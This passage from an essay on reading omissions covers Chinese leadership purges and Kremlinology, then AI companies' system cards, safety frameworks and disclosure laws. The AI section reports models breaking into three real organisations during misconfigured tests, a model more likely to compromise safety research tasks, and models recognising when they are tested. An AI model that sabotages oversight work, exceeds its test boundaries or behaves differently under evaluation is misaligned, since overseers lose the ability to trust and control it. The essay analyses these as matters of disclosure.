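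The October announcement confirmed the political trouble. The ministry accused the officers of serious breaches of party discipline and suspected crimes involving very large sums. Bribery would explain He Weidong's disappearance from public events, but so would a policy dispute or the loss of Xi Jinping's trust, and the authorities might well have announced corruption charges in any of these cases.

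## How such readings go wrong

In the summer of 2025, while He Weidong was still missing, foreign newspapers began to report that Xi Jinping might be losing power. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* quotes a summary of these reports. The Daily Telegraph saw signs that Xi could be in political trouble, and the New York Post claimed that he was "conspicuously missing from the pages of the People's Daily". One influencer insisted that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, was secretly running the country.

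The claim about *People's Daily* was easy to check because the paper has kept much the same length and format throughout its history. Lingua Sinica's *Xi Jinping* reports that Xi appeared in close to 600 headlines in 2025, more than three times as many as Premier Li Qiang, and that the gap did not narrow at any point in the year.

The Post had noticed a real change, though. Xi's headline count had fallen by 21 per cent, to about 600. Lingua Sinica suggests that this was because he travelled abroad less. The paper prints a separate article for each foreign leader he meets, so six meetings at one summit produce six headlines. Li Qiang went to some summits in his place, but the paper did not give Li the same treatment. Less travel probably explains only part of the fall, which was roughly 160 headlines. At six headlines per summit, Xi would have had to miss about 27 summits to account for all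 of it. Even so, a rival who was taking over should have appeared in more headlines than before, and nobody did. In October 2026 Xi was still widely expected to secure a fourth term the following year, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*.

Such readings can go wrong when people notice that something is scarce without knowing how scarce it usually is. A word like "conspicuously" with no number beside it is a warning sign. The count also has to cover a long enough period. Headlines about Xi follow the political calendar, so there may be fewer in July than in October.

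### One silence, opposite readings

On 24 January 2026 the Chinese authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. When the national legislature held its annual session in March, nobody mentioned either man. In Asia Sentinel's *Hidden Tensions in Beijing's Two Sessions*, Willy Lam of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, interpreted the silence as a sign of resistance in the army. He argued that Xi Jinping lacked the confidence to accuse Zhang openly because Zhang was still popular with senior officers.

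But on 25 January the army's own newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, had already named both generals on its front page and said they had "seriously trampled on" the system that gives Xi final authority over the armed forces. According to CNA's *Harsher rhetoric by PLA mouthpiece*, the newspaper had accused three earlier vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission only of "undermining" that system. A leader afraid of provoking Zhang's supporters would probably not have begun with the harshest charge, in a newspaper written for them. Lam could reply that the editorial caused an angry reaction and that Xi then retreated. That is possible, but he would need evidence of the reaction other than the silence.

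Asia Sentinel contrasts the silence about Zhang with the treatment of Bo Xilai, the Chongqing party chief who fell from power in 2012. At that year's session, the premier criticised Chongqing's government, but he didn't name Bo either. State media attacked Bo's "toxic influence" after his downfall, when his case was further along than Zhang's in March. The silence about Zhang was also incomplete. Xi told military delegates on 7 March that the army must contain no "double-hearted" people, and Lam himself said this was widely understood to mean the two generals.

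A British consultant gave Asia Sentinel a more innocent explanation, that the authorities wanted to keep the case quiet until the party had expelled Zhang and prosecutors could charge him.

Commentators have also treated several different silences as if they were the same. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese news, points out that the army declared its support within a day when two former vice-chairmen, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, were purged in 2014 and 2015. By 29 January 2026 the army had published no such statement about Zhang. Probe International's *Passive Resistance Spreading Beyond Military in China* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who said that units had ignored an order to pledge their loyalty. SinoInsider's *Why military units haven’t yet issued loyalty pledges* (2026) suggests instead that the leadership was vetting officers before accepting their pledges, as Mao did after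 the death of his deputy Lin Biao in 1971. The political scientist Clark Aoqi Wu, in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s century of purges*, treats the army's silence as obedience, with "no sign of resistance".

| What was missing | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges of support from army units | Officers refused to give them | The leadership was vetting officers first |
| Any mention of the generals at the March session | Xi was afraid of angering the army | Officials were waiting for the expulsion and charges |
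| Public complaints from officers | The army was obedient | Officers were afraid to speak |
| Removal of the generals' names from official websites | The struggle was continuing | Formal removal comes later |

The missing pledges are the most interesting of these clues because they depart from a pattern, though Chinascope draws that pattern from two cases. Both of those men had already retired, whereas Zhang was in office and had promoted many serving officers. The army may have behaved differently because it objected, or because the leadership changed its approach for a more dangerous case. SinoInsider's explanation is no better supported, since it rests on a single precedent from 1971.

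SinoInsider was more convincing about the websites. In January it argued that the generals' names would stay up until the authorities formally removed them from their posts. The names were still on the legislature's site on 13 March, and some analysts took this as a sign of infighting. They could have checked that reading against the case of He Weidong, whom the legislature dismissed three months after the party expelled him.

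Later events mostly support the innocent explanations. According to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state military commission in late August. On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken bribes, and that their cases would go to military prosecutors. Two days later the *PLA Daily* denounced them again by name. The authorities attacked the generals when the investigation opened and when it ended but said little in between, as the consultant's explanation would predict.

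Lam's reading is still possible, because Xi may have faced resistance in March and overcome it by September. However, silence was likely in March either way. If silence was 90 per cent likely with serious resistance in the army and 70 per cent likely without it, a reader who had put the chance of such resistance at 20 per cent should have raised it only to 24 per cent.

Zhang may well have disagreed with Xi, but that is a separate claim with different evidence. *Zhang Youxia’s Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026) argues that the two men differed over the army's development and training, based on what official statements said rather than what they left out. This avoids having to interpret silence, but the China Leadership Monitor warns that the authorities may have manufactured such statements to justify the purge.

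When two explanations both predict a silence, the analyst has to find something they predict differently, because more examples of the silence would fit both. Lam could have said in March what he expected if the army was resisting, such as Zhang retiring quietly instead of being prosecuted. The events of September would then have tested his reading.

### Absence taken for an execution

The first public hint of Zhang's fall was his absence from a study session for senior leaders on 20 January. CNA's *‘No absolute relationships’* reports that overseas Chinese-language and Taiwanese media noticed it before the official announcement. Successes like this can tempt people to conclude too much from later absences.

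In February 2016, South Korean media reported that North Korea had executed Ri Yong-gil, the chief of its army's general staff, for corruption and factional activity. Ri had been missing from events that someone in his position would normally attend. But he was alive, and in May North Korean state media listed him among the officials elected to senior bodies at a party congress. Another general had replaced him as chief of staff, so his absence did have a political cause.

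An unnamed source reported that Ri had been executed, and his absence seemed to confirm it. But he would have been just as absent after a demotion, so his absence could show only that he had probably lost his post. Anyone reporting something worse needs evidence that bears on it directly, because a demoted official can reappear at any time.

The same caution applies to counts of absent officials. The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* reports that 279 members attended the Central Committee's meeting in October 2026, compared with the 376 the party named in 2022. The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions, and the party had expelled other members earlier. The article attributes many, but not all, of the 97 absences to purges.

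### A theory that nothing can refute

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts known as Team B make its own assessment of Soviet strategic aims from the agency's intelligence. One question was whether the Soviet navy had a system for finding American submarines without relying on sound. The panel had no evidence that one was in service. It found this hard to understand because it believed the Soviets had worked hard on the problem, and it suggested that they might already have deployed a system.

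The panel could reasonably think that secrecy might hide a real system, and the research effort could justify a fairly high initial estimate of the chance that one existed. But if the Soviet navy could have hidden such a system perfectly, finding nothing should have left that estimate unchanged, so it could not count as further support.

This follows from the rules of probability. If H is the theory and E is the evidence a search might find, then

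P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The estimate before the search has to equal the average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system exists and a 25 per cent chance of finding traces of it. If finding traces would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, finding none has to lower it to 20 per cent. An analyst whose estimate would rise whatever the search found should have held a higher estimate from the start.

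Golitsyn's theory that Moscow and Beijing had staged their quarrel had the same defect, and more careful analysts' arguments can have it too. In July 2025 some observers thought that new regulations for the party's policymaking bodies would limit Xi's power. In the essay that China Heritage republished, an analyst who writes as Pixy replied that the leader of a Leninist party uses or discards rules as he needs. This is probably true of Xi. But if it applies to every rule, no regulation the party published could count as evidence that his power had shrunk.

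Pixy's essay also contains a good remedy from Martin Petersen, a former senior CIA official, who advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing if they are right but are not. For example, an analyst who thinks Xi is losing power should expect Xi's allies to lose important posts, and one who thinks Xi is secure should be able to say which dismissals would change their mind.

### Striking clues and hindsight

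Analysts of the January editorial concentrated on the phrase "trampled on". *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, from the Swedish research institute ISDP, also notes that both this editorial and the earlier one, on He Weidong and another officer, accused their targets of causing "immense damage" to the army's political life. Anyone who compares only the most striking phrase will exaggerate the difference between the two cases.

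A reader can also mistake an omission in a summary for one in the original. HK01's *張又俠、劉振立被查處*, an article on a Hong Kong news site, summarises the *PLA Daily*'s editorial of 23 September at length but doesn't mention the charge of trampling on Xi's authority. That omission may be the summariser's choice, so someone looking for signs of a compromise would have to check the editorial itself before concluding that the army had softened its line. They would also have to explain why the same summary calls the two men a major political danger that the party and army had removed. As with Rush's capital letters, the safeguard is to choose beforehand what to compare, and then to report the features that did not change as well as those that did.

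Hindsight makes clues look clearer than they were. In 2019 the party journal *Qiushi* published part of a speech Xi gave to officials in January 2013. Pixy says that if outsiders had known about it at the time, they would clearly have understood that Xi was an entirely different type of leader from his predecessors. This is doubtful, because people much closer to Xi misjudged him. According to Thomas in *A Matter of Perspective*, Xi's ally Chen Xi reportedly believed that Xi would wind down the anti-corruption campaign during his first term, and another ally, Wang Qishan, anticipated large-scale privatisation.

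Analysts can guard against this by writing down and dating their predictions. Jonathan Czin, a former CIA analyst of China, recommends working through possible events beforehand instead of fitting an explanation to them later. The media that noticed Zhang's absence on 20 January deserve credit because they published before the announcement. Wu's remark that Zhang's disappearance was "telling" is less impressive because he wrote it afterwards.

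### Reports that repeat one another

In 2022 the Wall Street Journal claimed that Premier Li Keqiang opposed Xi's strict COVID policy. Cai Xia, a retired professor at the party's main training school who now lives in exile in the United States, made a similar claim in *Foreign Affairs* shortly before that year's party congress. She wrote that a dispute among the leaders was becoming public and that Li might soon reach breaking point. Thomas points out that Cai's professorship had not ranked even among the party's top few thousand positions, though many readers would have taken her article as confirmation from an insider.

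Thomas thinks the claim was wrong. Li's economic measures, which some observers had called a rebellion, carried out Xi's own instruction to balance epidemic control with growth. At the congress, Xi won a third term and filled the top committees with his allies, and Li left the leadership. The public evidence for a split was weak, though this does not prove that Li privately agreed with Xi.

Repetition can badly mislead a reader who counts copied reports as independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a split and sees three reports, each twice as likely to appear if the split is real. If the reports are independent, all three together are eight times as likely to appear if the split is real, and the estimate rises to 67 per cent. If two of them copy the other, the three together are only twice as likely, and the estimate should rise only to 33 per cent.

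The claims about resistance in the army after Zhang's fall have the same weakness. In January 2026, SinoInsider listed a rumour that Xi had demanded public support from army commanders and that most had stayed silent. In February, Probe International published a similar story from "insiders", and Chinascope cited "multiple sources close to the Chinese military" for its account of discontent. Outsiders cannot tell whether these reports come from several witnesses or from one rumour that spread. Unless a reader can trace a report to someone in a position to know, it is safer to count them all as one.

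### Authors who know they are being read

The people who write official documents know that outsiders study them. Pixy calls the Chinese authorities' response "Counter-Pekingology". Officials keep minutes private, delay the publication of speeches and pass on orders orally. Semi-official accounts explain changes of wording so that readers reach the approved conclusion. "Well-informed sources" spread stories that nobody can check. Pixy documents few cases of deliberate misdirection, so it is hard to say how common such misdirection is, but withholding and delay are easy to confirm.

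Once drafters know which phrase analysts are watching, its absence becomes weaker evidence. At the company that nearly always reports its directors' unanimous support, the missing statement had a likelihood ratio of 10 (0.5 under disagreement to 0.05 without it). Suppose the drafters learn that outsiders look for the statement, and they restore it in four out of five cases where disagreement would have removed it. The probability of the omission under disagreement falls to 0.14 and the ratio to 2.8. If they also begin dropping the statement at random to confuse people, the ratio falls further.

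Signs that are hard to fake are more reliable. An editor can easily restore a phrase, but a leader who leaves a rival's protégé in command of troops is taking a risk. This supports Thomas's advice to compare any story about Chinese politics with promotions, purges and policies. Other officers also lost their positions after Zhang's fall, and these removals are better evidence about the balance of power than the legislature's omissions. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), thinks the removal of Zhang's protégés strengthened Xi's position.

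Votes are less useful when members are afraid. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that the committee "unanimously agreed" that the Politburo had made progress in many areas. Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, went further and told The Straits Times that the 33 expulsions showed Xi had the endorsement of the whole party. But people who have just watched their colleagues being expelled have strong reasons to vote yes, so the vote is good evidence that Xi could make them comply but not of what they thought.

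Analysts can also be too quick to suspect that signs were planted. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, asked who benefited from the 2025 rumours about Xi and whether they might lead the United States to misjudge China as weak. These are sensible questions, but Beijing could benefit from a rumour without having started it. Analysts who treat every convenient story as a plant will end up with a theory like Golitsyn's.

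### Whether it is better not to try

Readers who look for meaning in what a publication leaves out risk inventing it. Sceptics' best-known image of this danger comes from the title of a 1990 essay by Simon Leys, the pen name of the Belgian sinologist Pierre Ryckmans. It described the study of Chinese communism as the art of interpreting nonexistent inscriptions written in invisible ink on a blank page. The essay was nonetheless a tribute to László Ladány, a Jesuit priest in Hong Kong who had spent decades reading the official press and, in Leys's view, had done it superbly.

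In 2017, Jessica Batke and Oliver Melton asked, as Thomas quotes them, why people "keep writing about Chinese politics as if we know more than we do". The party controls even basic information about how its leaders deliberate and what they want, so analysts fill the gaps with assumptions and then base much larger judgments on them.

The record of forecasts about China's leadership gives reason to doubt such readings. Before the 2017 Party congress, some experts expected Xi to retire Li Keqiang early and to keep Wang Qishan past the normal retirement age, but he did neither. Many predicted that Chen Min'er and Hu Chunhua would both join the Politburo Standing Committee, but neither was promoted to it. In 2022 most observers expected Xi to keep a few moderates from other factions in the leadership, but he removed or demoted them.

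Better access might not have helped. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary until the leadership purged him in 1989, wrote that even in office he was constantly guessing what Deng Xiaoping was thinking. A foreigner reading the newspapers can hardly expect to know. Thomas adds that Western readers listen more to Chinese voices that tell them what they want to hear, including that Xi's policies are disastrous and that nobody likes them.

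This is a strong case against confident claims, but a weaker one against reading omissions at all. Forecasting a promotion means predicting a decision the leader may not have made yet, whereas a reader of omissions is usually trying to detect a dispute that already exists. Thomas also had to study official promotions and instructions to correct the story about Li Keqiang, and that is itself a way of reading the party's publications.

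Conquest had answered a similar attack in 1962. He argued that anyone who discusses what the Soviet government will do already has some view of the people and factions inside it, and that those who refuse to study the evidence about them must "just guess or intuit". He also objected to explaining Soviet decisions entirely by large social and economic forces, because a few politicians in Moscow decided which of those forces mattered.

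Conquest supported this with his own inference about Khrushchev's Secret Speech of 1956, which denounced Stalin's crimes at the 20th party congress. He had no inside information, but he saw signs of hesitation and confusion beforehand. He suggested that a group within the leadership might have forced the issue by threatening to appeal to the Central Committee or the congress, and that the speech was a reluctant compromise. In 1961 Khrushchev told another congress that Molotov, Malenkov and others had violently resisted raising the subject, and had agreed only when he threatened to put it to the delegates.

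The match is impressive, particularly on the threat. But Khrushchev was describing rivals he had defeated, and he had a strong motive to portray them as Stalin's defenders and himself as brave. Conquest also chose the example from his own book. He mentions other successes but doesn't list the inferences that failed, so readers can't tell from the essay how often he was right.

Analysts have an alternative to both guessing and reading small signs. They can start from how often serious disputes occur in similar institutions and move away from that figure only when the evidence is strong. Conquest might have called this Kremlinology too, since he said he was not looking for certainty. His argument works against people who would ignore the evidence altogether, but not against Batke and Melton, who complained that analysts sounded much surer than their evidence allowed.

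## What AI companies' safety documents are expected to say, and what they leave out

AI companies have told outsiders in advance some of what they will publish, which the Chinese Communist Party seldom does for its newspapers. The companies have promised governments that they will publish certain information about their most capable models, and some laws now require this. A reader can therefore use a company's previous system card, its safety framework, its public commitments and the law to list much of what a new system card should contain before opening it.

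### The company's own documents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model dated 24 July, is more than 190 pages long. It covers dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the model's behaviour as an agent, alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), welfare and general performance. The simplest check on the next card is to compare its contents list with this one.

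Anthropic has announced some of the gaps that this check might find. It writes in the card that it may skip expensive studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Its example is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic may also say less about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. If the card for a model that does not advance the frontier has no uplift trial, that is therefore very weak evidence of a dispute.

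The missing information may also be in another document. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report on all its models. The card only has to explain how the new model changes the latest report's assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, Model 2, that appears more powerful than any the company has released. No card is due for Model 2 because it has not been released, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers it.

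Companies also edit cards after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a log of such edits. On 10 February the company changed a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one covering "all future frontier models". According to the log, this corrected a misquotation, because the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card had already included the word "frontier". A reader with a copy of that older card can check this. Someone who compared only the two versions of the new card could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had narrowed its promise.

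### Commitments to governments

Google and other leading developers promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. They agreed that each report would cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

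At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they evaluate safety and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in assessing risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

The Seoul text allows a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the benefit of publishing it. The company makes that judgment itself, so it can leave out almost any single test result and still claim to have met its commitment, though it would find it harder to justify publishing nothing.

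### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have brought its text close to that of SB 53.

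| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A safety framework; with each new frontier model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the AI Office receives the full reports | Largely the same as California |
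| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance; the developer must describe their character and justification as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years | Allowed for security and commercial sensitivity, with no set format for marking them | Largely the same as California |
| Employees who report risks | Protection for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents; large developers must run an anonymous channel | Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities | No section of its own; New York's general labour law applies |

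None of the three requires a company to publish its employees' objections. A card that mentions no internal dissent can therefore comply fully with the law, and the omission gives no information about whether employees objected.

The law does make some other silences more informative. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Young and colleagues' model implies that silence deserves more weight when false statements are penalized. But $1 million is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who honestly thinks a risk is low can say so even if half the safety team disagrees.

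Marked redactions help the reader more than unmarked omissions. In a risk report written under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic says it removed text that would make misuse easier or reveal sensitive commercial information. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" and technical employees more broadly could see the full text, and the company asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. A manager who used a redaction to hide a dispute would therefore risk being noticed by the employees who took part in it. This protects outsiders less, because a reviewer's complaint helps them only if somebody publishes it.

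The research organisation METR published a review of the August Risk Report's section on misalignment in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. Without that disclosure, a reader could not have told a mild review from a censored one. It does not show whether any company has ever vetoed a review entirely, because a vetoed review would go unpublished.

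California's act protects covered employees who report concerns only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. A researcher who merely thinks that a risk rated "low" should have been "moderate" would probably not qualify. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but the act does not mention journalists. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about treating employees' public silence as agreement with the company's ratings.

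### What the indices find missing

An omission is surprising only if other companies usually include the item. Three indices give a rough idea of how often they do.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used in training. According to Stanford University (2025), the thirteen companies' scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

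The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. The index added several companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, and the researchers revised the indicators for the first time since 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is better evidence of a real change than the average because it concerns one company, but the new indicators affected Meta's score too.

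The meaning of an empty entry also depends on who prepared the company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, that submitted their own reports. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that left an item blank in its own report had at least seen the question, whereas a blank in a report prepared by the team may mean that the researchers overlooked a page the company had published.

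The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework. The other five had fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

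The last of these gaps matters most to someone looking for suppressed disagreement. The institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can override the Safety Advisory Group. Readers can notice that a later card leaves out a required approval only if the framework names a body that must give it.

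The grades are less useful than the facts behind them. The institute campaigns on AI risk. It gave companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's disagreement with the institute.

The AI Agent Index examines 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as web browsing with some independence. It covers 45 items of information on each agent, or 1,350 in all. Nothing public was found for 227 of these items (17 per cent) according to the index's website, though the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number as 198 (15 per cent). The gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Only 4 of the 30 agents had a system card of their own, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no third-party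 testing. Leon Staufer, who led the update, thinks many developers report on the safety of the underlying model and neglect the agent built on top of it.

These figures limit what one such gap can show. If about 83 per cent of agents come without internal safety results whether or not anyone disagrees, the likelihood ratio for a missing result cannot exceed 1/0.83, or 1.2, even if suppressed disagreement always led to the omission. A reader who initially put the probability of suppressed disagreement at 30 per cent could raise it only to 34 per cent. The true share of agents without results may be lower, because the researchers could have missed some. They gave developers four weeks to correct the record, but the AI Agent Index reports that only 23 per cent responded, with substantive comments in only 4 of 30 cases.

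### Results that outsiders cannot check

A company can also publish a result but leave out what others would need to test it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public.

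The same researchers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and its scores are too high as a result. This is an omission compared with Anthropic's earlier cards, but Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did, so a comparison with competitors alone would have favoured it. Anthropic's earlier cards are the better baseline for detecting a change, while competitors' cards help to show whether the change needs a special explanation. This one may not, since trade secrecy and a limited budget for writing up tests could easily account for it.

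The researchers also objected to where Anthropic put its bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found in tests that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the card reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Anyone who read far enough could find the result, so it does not count as an omission. The gap between headline and detail could come from an argument over how to present the result, or from one person writing the summary in a hurry.

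### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model, but published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn reported that there was still no card a week later. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

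Google published a short card in mid-April, which critics said lacked detail, and a more detailed one at the end of the month. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

The delay is good evidence about disclosure. Google had promised reports on models of this kind, but the public could use this one for weeks without a report. The "experimental" label was a poor excuse because the White House commitment covered public releases. TechCrunch noted that Google had also published no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was generally available, so the label could not explain that omission.

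But that earlier lapse also weakens the case for a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google was already behind with its cards, so the gap need not reflect anything unusual about this release. OpenAI had also released the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short. The experts Nolan and Kahn interviewed blamed the race to release products. The same gap would have appeared if everyone at Google had agreed to ship first and write the card later.

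Google's failure to answer a narrower question is more interesting. Fortune asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's safety institute, and the spokesperson's reply did not address this. Google knew the answer and had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so it had little reason to avoid saying yes if that was true. The answer may have been no, or Google may have agreed to keep the arrangement confidential. In either case Google would have been concealing a fact, but everyone there could have agreed to conceal it.

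### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic published its reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. It thought evaluation methods were often too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards at the higher levels that one company could hardly achieve by itself.

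Anthropic announced the new version, and anyone can compare it with the old one. California's law would have required it anyway to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Still, a published commitment may last only until the next version, so there is reason to save each version. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change, and one complaint in the index is that "moving goalpost" revisions have undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

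It would be surprising if nobody at Anthropic had objected to dropping such a prominent promise, but mainly because the company is large and the subject is important. The missing promise adds little evidence of disagreement. The published reasons could have persuaded a united leadership, or they could equally have been the winning side's arguments in a long internal fight whose losers accepted the result. Readers can't tell which happened from the policy alone, though insiders at some companies have later revealed it.

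Other companies' behaviour suggests a common cause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covers the institute's findings, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. These three companies and Anthropic have no common superior, unlike Chinese newspapers that all drop a phrase on the same day, but they compete for the same customers and staff. That competition would push each of them to weaken its commitments whether or not its employees agreed. If Anthropic alone had dropped its pledge, the reader would have had more reason to look for a cause inside the company.

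### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic assessed overall alignment risk as "very low" in its Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, it wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "is low". A reader who had only these two cards might conclude that the new model was more dangerous, or that people at Anthropic had disagreed about the risk and one side had prevailed.

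The earlier and intervening documents correct the first impression. They include Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, in which the company rated the risk that a model would undermine the organisation using it, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Date (2026) | Document | Assessment of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
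| 30 June | Card, Sonnet 5 | Very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
| 24 July | Card, Opus 5 | Very low |
| August | Risk Report | Low, raised from very low |
| 1 September | Card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |
| 22 September | Card, Opus 5.5 | Remains low, as in the August report |

The change came in August, before Opus 5.5 was released. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes it to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic refers readers to the August report but does not repeat the explanation.

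Poor test results for Opus 5.5 did not cause the change of word either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model scored better than any before it on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. The rating depends on how far Anthropic trusts its evidence about all its models, so it can get worse while one model's scores improve.

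Some of the ratings in the table are also not independent judgments. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 very low partly because the model was no more capable than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes similar reasoning for Opus 4.8, which inherited the risk profile of a more capable model without a new Risk Report. The critic thought "very low" was more reassuring than the evidence justified, partly because models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. A phrase that appears in several cards may come from a single decision, so its repetition isn't evidence that a new group of reviewers agreed each time.

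Anthropic replaced the reassuring word with a less reassuring one, which managers suppressing their staff's worries would not be expected to do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi also found the August report moderately encouraging, because the company had volunteered a good deal of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added that this depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

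Disagreement may still have played a part. The Opus 5 card appeared six days before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. If some employees already knew about them on 24 July, they may have argued against "very low" and lost, then won the argument in August. If they learned of the break-ins afterwards, everyone may have changed their minds together. The cards' wording fits both accounts, so to choose between them a reader would need to know when staff found out and what they told the people who set the rating.

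The labels "very low" and "low" are also too coarse to reveal much about the range of opinion. The summaries attach no probability to them, and the Sonnet 5 card shows that Anthropic could consider a risk higher than before without changing the label. If one reviewer puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100, they can approve the same sentence as long as both would call their estimate low.

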